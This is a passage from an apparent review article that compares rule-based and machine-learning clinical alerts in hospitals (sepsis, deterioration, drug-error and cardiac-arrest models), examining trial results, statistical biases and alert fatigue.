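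The relevance figures for the two systems may be based on different definitions. MedAware reports that 16% of the older system's alerts were clinically relevant, which equals the sum of the accepted alerts and the overrides that an expert panel had judged unjustified. The 85% it reports for its own system presumably comes from the ward's ratings of the alerts.

The claim that MedAware led to eight times as many changes as the older system is true only per alert. Per prescription, the older system led to about 11 times as many changes as MedAware. The table applies the company's percentages to 10,000 prescriptions and counts each prescription with a warning as one alert.

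| Per 10,000 prescriptions | Older rules | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 3,710 | 40 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 594 | 34 |
| Changed prescriptions | 197 | 17 |
| Alerts for each change | 19 | 2.3 |

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim without this qualification. Eyal Zimlichman, who works at Sheba, co-wrote both this paper and the Sheba study.

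A hospital that switched off its rules and relied on MedAware could lose hundreds of relevant warnings for every 10,000 prescriptions, which is easy to miss in a table of percentages. This doesn't make the older system better, because doctors had to deal with 19 of its alerts for every change they made, and nobody knows how many of the changes prompted by either system prevented harm.

*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), a Boston study, comes closer to comparing the two on the same patients. Researchers ran MedAware, a machine learning system, on outpatient records from two academic hospitals for 2009 to 2013. It produced 10,668 alerts, and the hospitals' existing software would not have raised 68.2% of them. Reviewers checked 300 of the alerts against the patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid. The company that makes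 MedAware took no part in designing or funding the study, according to MedCity News.

The overlap between MedAware's alerts and the rules' alerts depended heavily on the kind of error. Dark Daily, a news site for clinical laboratories, reports that 99.2% of MedAware's alerts about drugs that did not fit the patient were ones the rules had not raised, compared with only 10.6% of its alerts about doses. The researchers conclude that software like this can complement rules. Their evidence supports that better than it supports replacing rules, because they looked for errors that MedAware caught and the rules missed. A hospital thinking of dropping its rules would also need to know which errors the rules catch and MedAware misses. No doctor saw the alerts at the time, so the study also can't show how many prescriptions would have changed.

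Later work has similar gaps. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, another learned system, which raised alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, but some acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record. The study had no comparison group, and compared its results with override rates that other researchers had published for rules. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a test at one hospital in which a hybrid system was more accurate than traditional decision support at finding prescriptions with a high risk of error.

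### A simple rule and deaths in hospital

Better accuracy may not reduce deaths, and a crude rule may still help if staff respond to it well. The SCREEN trial tested one of the crudest rules, the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), which gives one point each for breathing at least 22 times a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. The woman with the chest infection, who scored 6 on NEWS2, would score 0 on qSOFA. In SCREEN, the alert fired when a patient had at least two of these signs within 12 hours.

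The trial took place in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. At first, the software calculated alerts on all 45 wards without showing them to staff. The wards then switched to visible alerts in random order, five at a time. After the switch, nurses and doctors also got prompts to examine the patient and to consider tests, fluids and antibiotics. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports a total of 60,055 patients. The software generated alerts for 14.6% of patients on wards where staff could see them and 17.6% of the others.

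Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) when they could not. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), which would mean one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

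Some adjustment was clearly necessary because, in this kind of trial, most patients with visible alerts arrive later than most patients without them, and here a pandemic began in between. In the screening group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after the adjustment, so the finding depends on whether the statistical model estimated the effect of time correctly.

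The benefit is also large relative to the change in care. One death prevented per 206 patients is about 143 deaths in all. In the 12 hours after an alert, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4% of patients when the alert was visible and 6.8% when it was hidden, a difference of roughly 330 people over the 4,299 patients with visible alerts. More patients also had blood cultures and new antibiotics at some point during their stay. These changes may have prevented 143 deaths, but few treatments on a general ward work that well.

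However, the comparison was weaker than intended. Nurses acknowledged about 12% of the alerts that were supposed to be hidden, probably because some patients moved between wards. This would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

The other outcomes were mixed. After adjustment, patients in the screening group were 14% less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure, although their unadjusted rate was slightly higher (2.9% versus 2.8%). They also had 12% lower odds of acquiring bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. But their odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 50%), their odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher (11% to 31%), and their odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which often follows antibiotic treatment, were 30% higher (3% to 65%). The alerts may have caused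 some of these increases by encouraging more treatment. The screened patients may also have been sicker in ways the adjustment did not capture, in which case the trial would understate the benefit and overstate the harms.

Both groups in SCREEN had the same rule, so the trial measured the effect of showing the rule's alerts to staff and prompting them to act. It provides no direct evidence on whether a learned model would have done better or worse. Seven earlier randomised trials of sepsis alerts, with 3,409 septic patients in total, gave a similar but much less certain estimate (pooled odds ratio for death 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18).

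### Learned models and deaths

The CONCERN trial tested a learned model that relies partly on nurses' judgement. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more comments, and the model estimates risk from such patterns in the record. Researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems either to show the model's score or to continue as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays.

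Patients on units with the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), and their stays were about 11% shorter. Their risk of an unplanned move to intensive care was about 25% higher. Staff may have moved patients in time to save them, or may have moved some who would have recovered on the ward. The lower risk of death makes the first explanation more likely, though both could be true.

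The model therefore partly detects a concern that a nurse already has. Displaying that concern in the record as a risk score may bring it to the doctor sooner. If so, the model's accuracy depends on how nurses work, and a hospital that required observations at fixed times would remove some of the information the model uses.

A trial in Taiwan tested a neural network that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) and alerts the doctor if the recording suggests a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received the alerts and 4.3% when they did not (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was larger among patients whose ECGs the network had rated high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69), as expected if the alerts caused it.

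The ranking of these effects depends on which learned model is compared with the rule. Statisticians sometimes compare two treatments that nobody has tested against each other by dividing one's effect by the other's, if both were tested against the same alternative. Dividing CONCERN's 0.64 by SCREEN's 0.85 gives 0.75 (95% confidence interval about 0.61 to 0.93), which would mean a 25% lower risk of death with a learned model than with a rule. Using the ECG trial in place of CONCERN gives 0.98, or practically no difference.

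Neither number means much, because the method works only if the trials are alike in everything that affects the size of the benefit, and these were not. Ordinary care on a Saudi ward in 2020 differed from ordinary care in an American hospital, and an alert can prevent fewer deaths where staff already notice deterioration quickly. SCREEN's alerts were meant for sepsis, while CONCERN's score covered deterioration of any kind. SCREEN counted deaths in hospital, whereas the Taiwanese trial also counted deaths after discharge.

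The responses also differed. A qSOFA alert came with a list of actions for one condition, whereas staff who saw a high CONCERN score had to work out why the patient was at risk. If the hospitals had swapped algorithms, the order of the results might have been reversed.

### Trials that come closer to a direct test

Shimabukuro and colleagues published the best-known direct test in 2017, a small trial of 142 patients in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The hospital's existing sepsis detector covered all the patients, and a learned model also sent alerts for 67 of them, chosen at random. Six of the 67 died (9%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21%). The average hospital stay was 10.3 days for the 67 and 13.0 days for the others.

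So few patients died that, with two more deaths in the model's group, chance could easily have explained the difference. Staff knew which patients had the extra alerts, and employees of Dascena, the company that developed the model, were among the researchers. The trial also added the model to the existing detector, which gave patients in the model's group an extra chance of an alert, so a second rule might have helped them too.

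Studies that replace one algorithm with another have mostly measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model in the same workflow, but both versions are learned and they measured accuracy. Another team compared a learned tool with older ones for predicting falls and pressure injuries in hospital. The team reported only the tools' performance, because practical obstacles prevented a test of clinical benefit before the tools went into wide use.

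*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes VTE-AI, one of two current trials that combine a learned model with a prompt. The trial is planned to run until September 2027 at four hospitals in Tennessee. Its model is a logistic regression that uses 25 factors to estimate a patient's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital. If the risk is above 3.6% and doctors have neither ordered a preventive drug nor recorded a reason against one, the system prompts them to reconsider. Half of the high-risk patients are randomly assigned to this system and half to standard care, which already includes suggestions in the admission forms that doctors fill in. The researchers hope to cut the share of patients with clots from 4.3% to 2.2%, and need 2,236 hospital stays to detect a difference that large.

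Even if the prompts prevent clots, the trial will not show how much the model contributed. A plain rule could send the same prompt for every patient who is not on a preventive drug and has no recorded reason to go without one. It would reach everyone the model reaches, plus many patients at low risk. The model's likely advantage is that it spares doctors those extra prompts and low-risk patients a drug that can cause bleeding. The trial would need a third group, with prompts sent by the rule, to measure that advantage.

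The mPROVEN trial does have three groups, but its model selects the patients in all of them. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes a gradient-boosted model that predicts which patients will overdose on opioids in the next three months. The researchers randomly assigned 181 primary care practices, most of them in Pennsylvania, to one of three arrangements:

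- usual care
- a passive flag in the record of each high-risk patient
- the flag plus prompts, which suggest naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses) or ask doctors to justify a risky prescription

The trial can therefore separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the prompts, but it can't compare the model with a rule. The third arrangement also uses written rules. The model classifies patients as high risk, and the rules set when a justification is requested, such as when the daily opioid dose exceeds the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine.

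The researchers chose a learned model because of their earlier work on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. More than 90% of overdoses occurred in the groups that their algorithms rated highest-risk, whereas a common rule based on high opioid doses missed 70% to 90% of the people who overdosed. This comparison is fair only if both methods flag the same number of people.

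Overdoses are too rare for a trial of about 800 patients to detect a difference, so mPROVEN's main outcome is a three-point score for safer prescribing. A patient gets one point each for having naloxone, not being on a high opioid dose, and not taking opioids together with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 12% of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3% with the flag, and 20.7% with both the flag and the prompts. They expect results by mid-2027.

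## The same algorithm used in different ways

mPROVEN is still running, but researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee have finished a smaller trial of the same kind, which compared two ways of showing one model's output.

### A pop-up against a passive display

*Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support* (Walsh, Ripperger et al., 2024) reports a trial that used a statistical model to estimate in real time how likely a patient was to attempt suicide. The trial ran in three neurology clinics for adult outpatients from August 2022 to February 2023. When the model rated a patient as high-risk, the software prompted the clinician to consider screening for suicidal thoughts, using either an interruptive alert (289 visits) or a passive prompt (307 visits), chosen at random.

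Clinicians decided to screen in 121 of the visits with a pop-up (42%) and in 12 of the others (4%). They were about 11 times as likely to decide to screen after a pop-up, which is a very large effect for a change in presentation. The odds ratio of 17.7 makes the effect sound larger than it was. The model and the clinics were the same in both groups, so the pop-up almost certainly caused the difference.

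The trial measured how clinicians responded rather than whether patients were harmed. Because a decision to screen could be little more than a click, the researchers checked the chart of every visit for an assessment of suicide risk. They found one after 11 of the 12 decisions to screen made with the passive display, but only 63 of the 121 made with the pop-up. Some clinicians may have clicked to make the alert go away, and others may have talked to the patient without writing it down. Clinicians documented assessments in 22% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of the others, so the pop-up increased documented assessments about sixfold.

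Neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts. When no events occur among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 289 visits. The trial was therefore far too small to show whether the pop-up prevented any suicide attempts. It also had no group without decision support, and Walsh and colleagues call for large trials that include one.

Very few researchers have compared two ways of using one model like this. Most compare using a model with not using it, by having the software score every patient but show staff the scores for only some of them. A hidden score cannot affect care, so these studies measure the combined effect of the algorithm and the staff's response. If patients do better when staff see the score, both probably worked. If they do no better, the algorithm may have flagged the wrong patients, or staff may have had nothing useful to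 do for the right ones. Such studies are more informative about use when several hospitals have tried the same algorithm with different responses.

### One deterioration score at Stanford and in New Jersey

The Epic Deterioration Index is a good candidate for comparing different uses of one algorithm, because hundreds of hospitals use it. At Yale's hospitals, it was less accurate than the hand-scored National Early Warning Score (NEWS), so any benefit from it would suggest that a mediocre score can help if staff respond well.

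*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied the index at Stanford Hospital in California. The index is a form of logistic regression on 31 measurements that gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Stanford set the alert threshold at 65. In a local test of predicting deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead, sensitivity and positive predictive value at that threshold were each only about 20%.

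The alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor and prompted them to meet, work through a checklist of possible reasons for the deterioration and consider preventive steps. It did not require any particular action. Stanford introduced the system on one general medical unit in January 2021 and on three more by October.

The researchers had no randomised comparison group, so they used a regression discontinuity design. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second patient's nurse and doctor get an alert. The method fits one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, giving most weight to patients close to 65, and measures the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

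effect = rate expected just above 65 − rate expected just below 65

Sicker patients have more emergencies, so without alerts the emergency rate should rise smoothly with the score. A sudden drop at 65 suggests that the alert lowered the rate.

Gallo and colleagues looked for a drop in escalations, which they defined as a call to the rapid response team, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Of the 9,938 patients admitted to the four units, 963 had a peak score within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the rate of escalation fell by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

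Several checks support this result. Patients just above and just below a score of 65 were similar in age and earlier illnesses. The researchers also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores staff had not seen, either because their unit had not started the alerts yet or because it was not in the pilot. Among these patients, the rate was 2.7 points higher just above 65, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cause of the drop was therefore probably connected with the alerts.

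The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers had to choose how far from 65 a patient's score could be for the patient to be included. An automatic procedure gave about 6 points, which would have produced a larger effect of 11.9 points, but they chose 7 to be conservative. When the range was wider than 9 points, the confidence interval included zero. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold. Staff may recognise that a patient with a score of 85 is very ill without an alert, and a patient with a score of 30 has little to gain from one.

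Using the peak score could have hidden some of the benefit. Suppose a patient's score would have climbed to 75, but prompt treatment after the alert stopped it at 66. That patient would count among those just above the threshold, despite being sicker than the others in that group. If this happened often, unusually many patients would have peaked just above 65, but the researchers found no sign of that.

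The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. Staff decide when to call the rapid response team and when to move a patient to intensive care. The meeting may have lowered the count by preventing emergencies, or by making a nurse and doctor who had just discussed a patient feel less need to call the team. Deaths would be a better guide, but the estimated effect was close to zero (0.4 points lower), with a confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher.

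RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same index differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee tested the index at the group's main hospital in 2023 and adjusted it because it was too sensitive. The committee chose to send the most serious alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor, to reduce paperwork and delays. The alerts arrive on the team's phones. The software withholds an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

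Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% before the AI tool was introduced to 18.6% afterwards.

| | Stanford | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 65 | 60 |
| Who gets the alert | The patient's nurse and doctor | The rapid response team |
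| Expected response | A meeting with a checklist | An assessment at the bedside |
| Comparison | Patients just above and just below the threshold | High-risk patients before and after the rollout |
| Rapid response calls | Counted as a bad outcome; escalations fell by 10.4 points | Counted as part of the response; rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays |
| Deaths | No clear change | Fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |

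Researchers at Stanford counted fewer calls to the rapid response team as a success, while those at RWJBarnabas reported more calls as a sign that the system was working. Both interpretations are reasonable because a call can mean that staff missed an early warning or that they acted on one. Call rates therefore cannot show which hospital used the index better.

Deaths are easier to interpret, but a lot besides the alerts changed between the two periods. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) reports that the group had also introduced a sepsis alert with standard treatment orders, begun reviewing deaths for lessons, and worked on ventilator care, staffing and bed numbers in intensive care. The group was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system. Its chief medical officer told Cheney in June 2024 that mortality across its hospitals had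 fallen by 20% in two years, almost the same as the 19% relative fall among high-risk patients in the later study. If the alerts were the main cause, deaths should have fallen faster among the patients who triggered them than among everyone else. However, the two figures cover different periods, and high-risk patients probably account for many of the deaths in both.

A change in who gets flagged could also lower the death rate. Suppose 1,000 patients reach the threshold and 231 die. Nurses then start recording vital signs more often, and the software flags 250 more patients with brief, mild abnormalities, of whom 5 die. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.9% (236 of 1,250) without anyone living longer. Adjusting for how ill patients were should remove part of this effect. The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw percentages and by 18% after adjustment, so patients in the later period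 seem to have been somewhat less ill.

Even the adjusted figure is surprisingly large for the accompanying change in care. An 18% fall in the odds of death means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while the rapid response team was called to about 12 more patients per 100. If the whole benefit came from those extra visits, more than one in four of them would have saved a life. Some of the benefit could instead have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway.

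RWJBarnabas Health quotes Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, as saying that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The study does not support separating the two so clearly. The hospitals did not try the same team, training and phone alerts with NEWS or with no score, so nobody knows how much the partnership would have achieved without the index.

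### Trials that show alerts to some patients' clinicians and hide them from others

Sending alerts to a rapid response team looks less impressive in a randomised trial. Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis had first tried paging alerts to the nurse manager on each ward. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested that arrangement on eight general wards between 2007 and 2011. Patients who triggered an alert were much more likely than others to die or go to intensive care, so the algorithm was identifying patients at risk. But patients who triggered alerts did no better on wards where the nurse manager was paged.

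The hospital then changed who received the alerts. Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, randomly assigned 571 patients to have their alerts either sent to the rapid response team or hidden. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. A trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate benefit, since the result is compatible with odds of going to intensive care anywhere from about a third lower to about 50% higher. The outcome also has the same problem as Stanford's, because staff decide who goes to intensive care.

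Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a more favourable study of 2,740 patients on four units of its New York hospital. A machine learning model produced alerts for all the patients, but only some alerts were sent to nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts were sent were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up and less likely to die. These patients were not chosen at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

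### Faster antibiotics with an inaccurate sepsis model

The most encouraging randomised result comes from the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases in the University of Michigan's evaluation. MetroHealth tested it in a five-month trial of 598 patients in its Cleveland emergency department in 2019. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the software showed the warning to the doctor and notified a pharmacist, while for the rest it hid the warning.

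Patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival when staff could see their warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when staff could not. Patients whose warnings were visible also had more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1, compared with 22.5). This measure combines survival with length of stay, so someone who goes home after five days and is still alive on day 28 scores 23.

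Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, says that other studies had "assessed how that score worked in isolation", which is not how a hospital would use it. That is a fair description of the Michigan evaluation, but the two results do not conflict. The Michigan evaluation measured how many of the hospital's sepsis patients the model found, while the MetroHealth trial tested whether flagged patients did better if staff knew about the flag. A model can miss most cases and still help with the ones it catches, provided that staff do not take the lack of an alert as evidence that a patient does not have sepsis.

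The gain of a day and a half seems large for antibiotics that arrived about 40 minutes sooner, so chance may have inflated it. The trial also cannot show how much the pharmacists contributed, because MetroHealth had no third group in which only the doctor got the warning. A pharmacist who knows about a warning can prepare the drug or ask the doctor why nobody has ordered it, which might matter a great deal in a crowded emergency department.

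### A risk display that did not help

At the University of Virginia, staff on a ward for heart patients could see each patient's estimated risk of an imminent emergency on a screen. The system, CoMET, estimates this risk using statistical models and data from bedside heart monitors, according to the trial plan, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021). Staff received substantial training, but the hospital did not tell them to take any particular action when the risk rose.

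*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from an 85-bed ward. The researchers randomly assigned groups of patients, over 10,422 hospital visits, to have their risk displayed or not. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests, and emergency intubations, operations and moves to intensive care. The display made no difference to the main outcome. Among patients who had one of these events, those with the display had gone longer without one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

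The score seems to have contained some information. Patients whose risk spiked stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because patients who stay longer have more time to have a spike.

The result may be due to a passive display changing little. At Vanderbilt, only 4% of the passive prompts shown to clinicians led to a decision to screen, and CoMET required even less of staff. But a flaw in the trial could have hidden a real benefit. Staff moved 11% of the patients into or out of the beds with a display, and the researchers had to drop those patients from the analysis. Keim‐Malpass and colleagues report that staff tended to move sicker patients into the beds with a display.

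Excluding patients whom staff move to beds with a display can badly distort a study's result. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and only one group has the display. In each group, 100 patients are very ill and have a 30% chance of an emergency, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. Without the display, 48 patients have an emergency (4.8%). The display prevents a fifth of emergencies, so the group with it has about 38 (3.8%). If staff move 50 of the very ill patients from ordinary beds to beds with a display, and the researchers exclude them, that leaves 33 emergencies among the 950 remaining patients in ordinary beds (3.5%). The rate is now lower without the display, so the display appears to cause a few emergencies even though it prevents a fifth of them.

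The moves were a way of using the system. Nurses and doctors who thought the display was useful gave it to the patients they were most worried about. This was sensible care, but it made the trial harder to interpret.

### The same kidney alert in six hospitals

All of these examples use learned models or statistical scores. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a written rule. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and doctors define it by how much and how quickly the creatinine in a patient's blood rises. The rule applied that definition, so its alerts were almost guaranteed to be correct. This makes the study a useful test of whether an accurate alert is enough.

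The trial included 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For a random half of them, a pop-up with suggested orders appeared when a clinician opened the record. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of the others had died, started dialysis or suffered further kidney damage. The alerts prompted some changes in care, but these did not improve the overall result.

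The average hid a worrying difference between hospitals. In the two of the six that were not teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If about half of these patients had alerts, that is roughly 27 additional deaths.

The difference could be due to chance, since these hospitals had only 13% of the patients and comparing several hospitals and outcomes will sometimes produce a large difference by accident. But the team had planned to analyse each hospital separately, and a gap this wide would be rare if the alerts had no effect there. The measured changes in kidney care did not seem to explain the deaths. Teaching hospitals may have more junior doctors and kidney specialists available to decide what an alert means for a particular patient, but the trial did not test this.

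If the difference is real, it is the kind of result expected by people who insist on judging an algorithm together with its use. The hospitals had the same rule and the same pop-up, but the alert was harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The difference would also mean that accuracy protects patients less than it seems to, because a correct alert can still lead a clinician to stop a drug the patient needs or give fluid to someone who already has too much.

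### Why it misleads to compare answered alerts with ignored ones

Some researchers have tried to measure the effect of use by showing staff every alert, then comparing patients whose clinicians responded with patients whose clinicians did not. All the patients have the same algorithm, but clinicians decide which alerts to answer, and their reasons may be related to how the patient would do anyway.

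The best-known example is a 2022 study by Adams, Henry and colleagues of TREWS, a learned model that warns of sepsis. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

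A quick response may well have saved some of these patients. But suppose it had no effect, and that the day shift answers 80% of alerts while the understaffed night shift answers 30%. Suppose also that patients flagged at night are more likely to die because the rest of their care is slower.

| | Clinician responded | Clinician did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Day (10% die either way) | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
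| Night (20% die either way) | 300 patients, 60 deaths | 700 patients, 140 deaths |
| Total | 1,100 patients, 140 deaths (12.7%) | 900 patients, 160 deaths (17.8%) |

In this invented hospital, patients whose clinicians responded are 28% less likely to die, even though responding had no effect. Researchers who analyzed day and night patients separately would find no such difference. But they can adjust only for what the hospital recorded, and medical records rarely show how busy the doctor was or how obvious the sepsis looked at the bedside.

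The opposite bias can make a useful alert appear useless. If doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst, prompt responses will be associated with more deaths. Researchers often cannot tell which bias is stronger.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, used the same approach at Inha University Hospital in South Korea. They tested DeepCARS, a neural network that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs. During 2023, the hospital had 35,627 eligible admissions to general wards, and 2,906 of them triggered an alert. In 1,409 of those cases, staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours. The researchers called these patients the guided group and classified the remaining 1,497 as usual care.

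Fifteen patients (1.06%) in the guided group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 31 (2.07%) in the usual care group. After adjustment, the guided group had a 46% lower risk of cardiac arrest on the ward and a 35% lower risk of dying in hospital.

As in the invented hospital, the rapid response team worked limited hours, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and many of the patients in the usual care group were on the wards when it was off duty. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They adjusted for the day of the week a patient was admitted, but not for the hour the alert went off. They had also planned to account for patients' other illnesses but could not get the data.

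They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference only if it were linked to both the response and cardiac arrest by risk ratios of about 3.1 each, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But a factor with risk ratios of only 1.54 could make the result compatible with no effect, and being flagged at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could plausibly be such a factor.

Timing creates a second bias that adjusting for illness cannot remove. Patients could join the guided group only if they had no cardiac arrest before staff responded. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and 10 have a cardiac arrest in the next 12 hours, before any response. Staff then reassess a random half of the remaining 990, and the reassessment has no effect. Ten more patients later have an arrest, five from each half. The reassessed group has 5 arrests among 495 patients (1.0%). If the researchers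 count everyone else as having had no response, that group has 15 arrests among 505 patients (3.0%), so the ineffective reassessment appears to reduce the risk of arrest by two thirds.

It is not clear how many of the 31 arrests at Inha happened this early. But the study's survival curves measure time from the response for guided patients and from the alert for the others, which favors the guided patients. The same problems also affect the study's finding that patients whose clinicians took 20 to 24 hours to respond had ten times as many bad outcomes as those whose clinicians responded within four hours. Several of the researchers worked for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

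### Comparing everyone, whatever their clinicians did

The usual solution is to compare all patients whose clinicians could see the alerts with all those whose clinicians could not, whether or not anyone responded. SCREEN and CONCERN did this, and so in effect did the Stanford study, which grouped patients by their scores and not by whether staff had held the meeting. Because this comparison includes ignored alerts, the measured effect will usually be smaller than the effect of a response, but closer to what a hospital can expect if it buys the system.

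DeepCARS has now been studied in this broader way in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, which covers 164,761 admissions to three smaller Korean hospitals that introduced the software at different times. Cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less common once a hospital had the software (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96), and deaths in hospital were 15% less common.

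The 21% fall and the 46% fall at Inha describe different groups, so bias need not explain the gap between them. At Inha, 24 of the 70 cardiac arrests happened to patients who never triggered an alert, and about half of the alerts got no response. If all 2,906 flagged patients had had the same risk as the usual care group, about 60 of them would have had an arrest instead of 46. The hospital's total would have been 84 instead of 70, so the responses would have prevented about 17% of all its arrests, which is close to the 21% in the other study.

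This agreement makes the Inha result somewhat more believable, though the broader study also has weaknesses. Its starting dates were not random, and other improvements in the hospitals could have reduced arrests at the same time. An alert may also lead a doctor to ask whether the patient would want resuscitation. If the patient says no and later dies, nobody attempts resuscitation and the hospital may not record a cardiac arrest. That could lower the number of recorded arrests without saving anyone, but it would not explain why deaths also fell.

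A randomised trial of DeepCARS should give a better answer. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to introduce the software to groups of patients at several Korean hospitals in random order, much as SCREEN did with Saudi wards. In a trial of that design, patients whose alerts go unanswered still count towards the software's results.

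## Why clinicians ignore alerts

About half of the DeepCARS alerts at Inha got no response within 24 hours, and doctors at a large Israeli hospital accepted about one in twenty of their rule-based drug alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Most research on alert fatigue concerns drug-safety rules, but replacing rules with a learned model does not necessarily prevent it. The sepsis alerts that overwhelmed nurses at the University of Michigan in April 2020 came from a learned model.

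### How to measure alert fatigue

Researchers often write about alert fatigue without saying how they would recognise it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which measured fatigue by the number of alerts. Under that definition, the theory that large numbers of alerts cause fatigue is circular and can't be tested.

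Twelve of the reviews reported how many alerts fired and ten reported how often clinicians overrode them, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. If clinicians respond appropriately to 80% of a new system's alerts in its first three months but 60% a year later, and staffing and patients have not changed, fatigue is a plausible cause. If the rate was already 60% in the first week, the alerts were probably badly designed.

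Nobody has validated this measure yet. Using it means judging from patients' charts whether each response was appropriate, which takes far more work than counting clicks. It could also miss fatigue in a hospital where older alerts had already worn clinicians out before the new system arrived, because their baseline would be low and might not fall further.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

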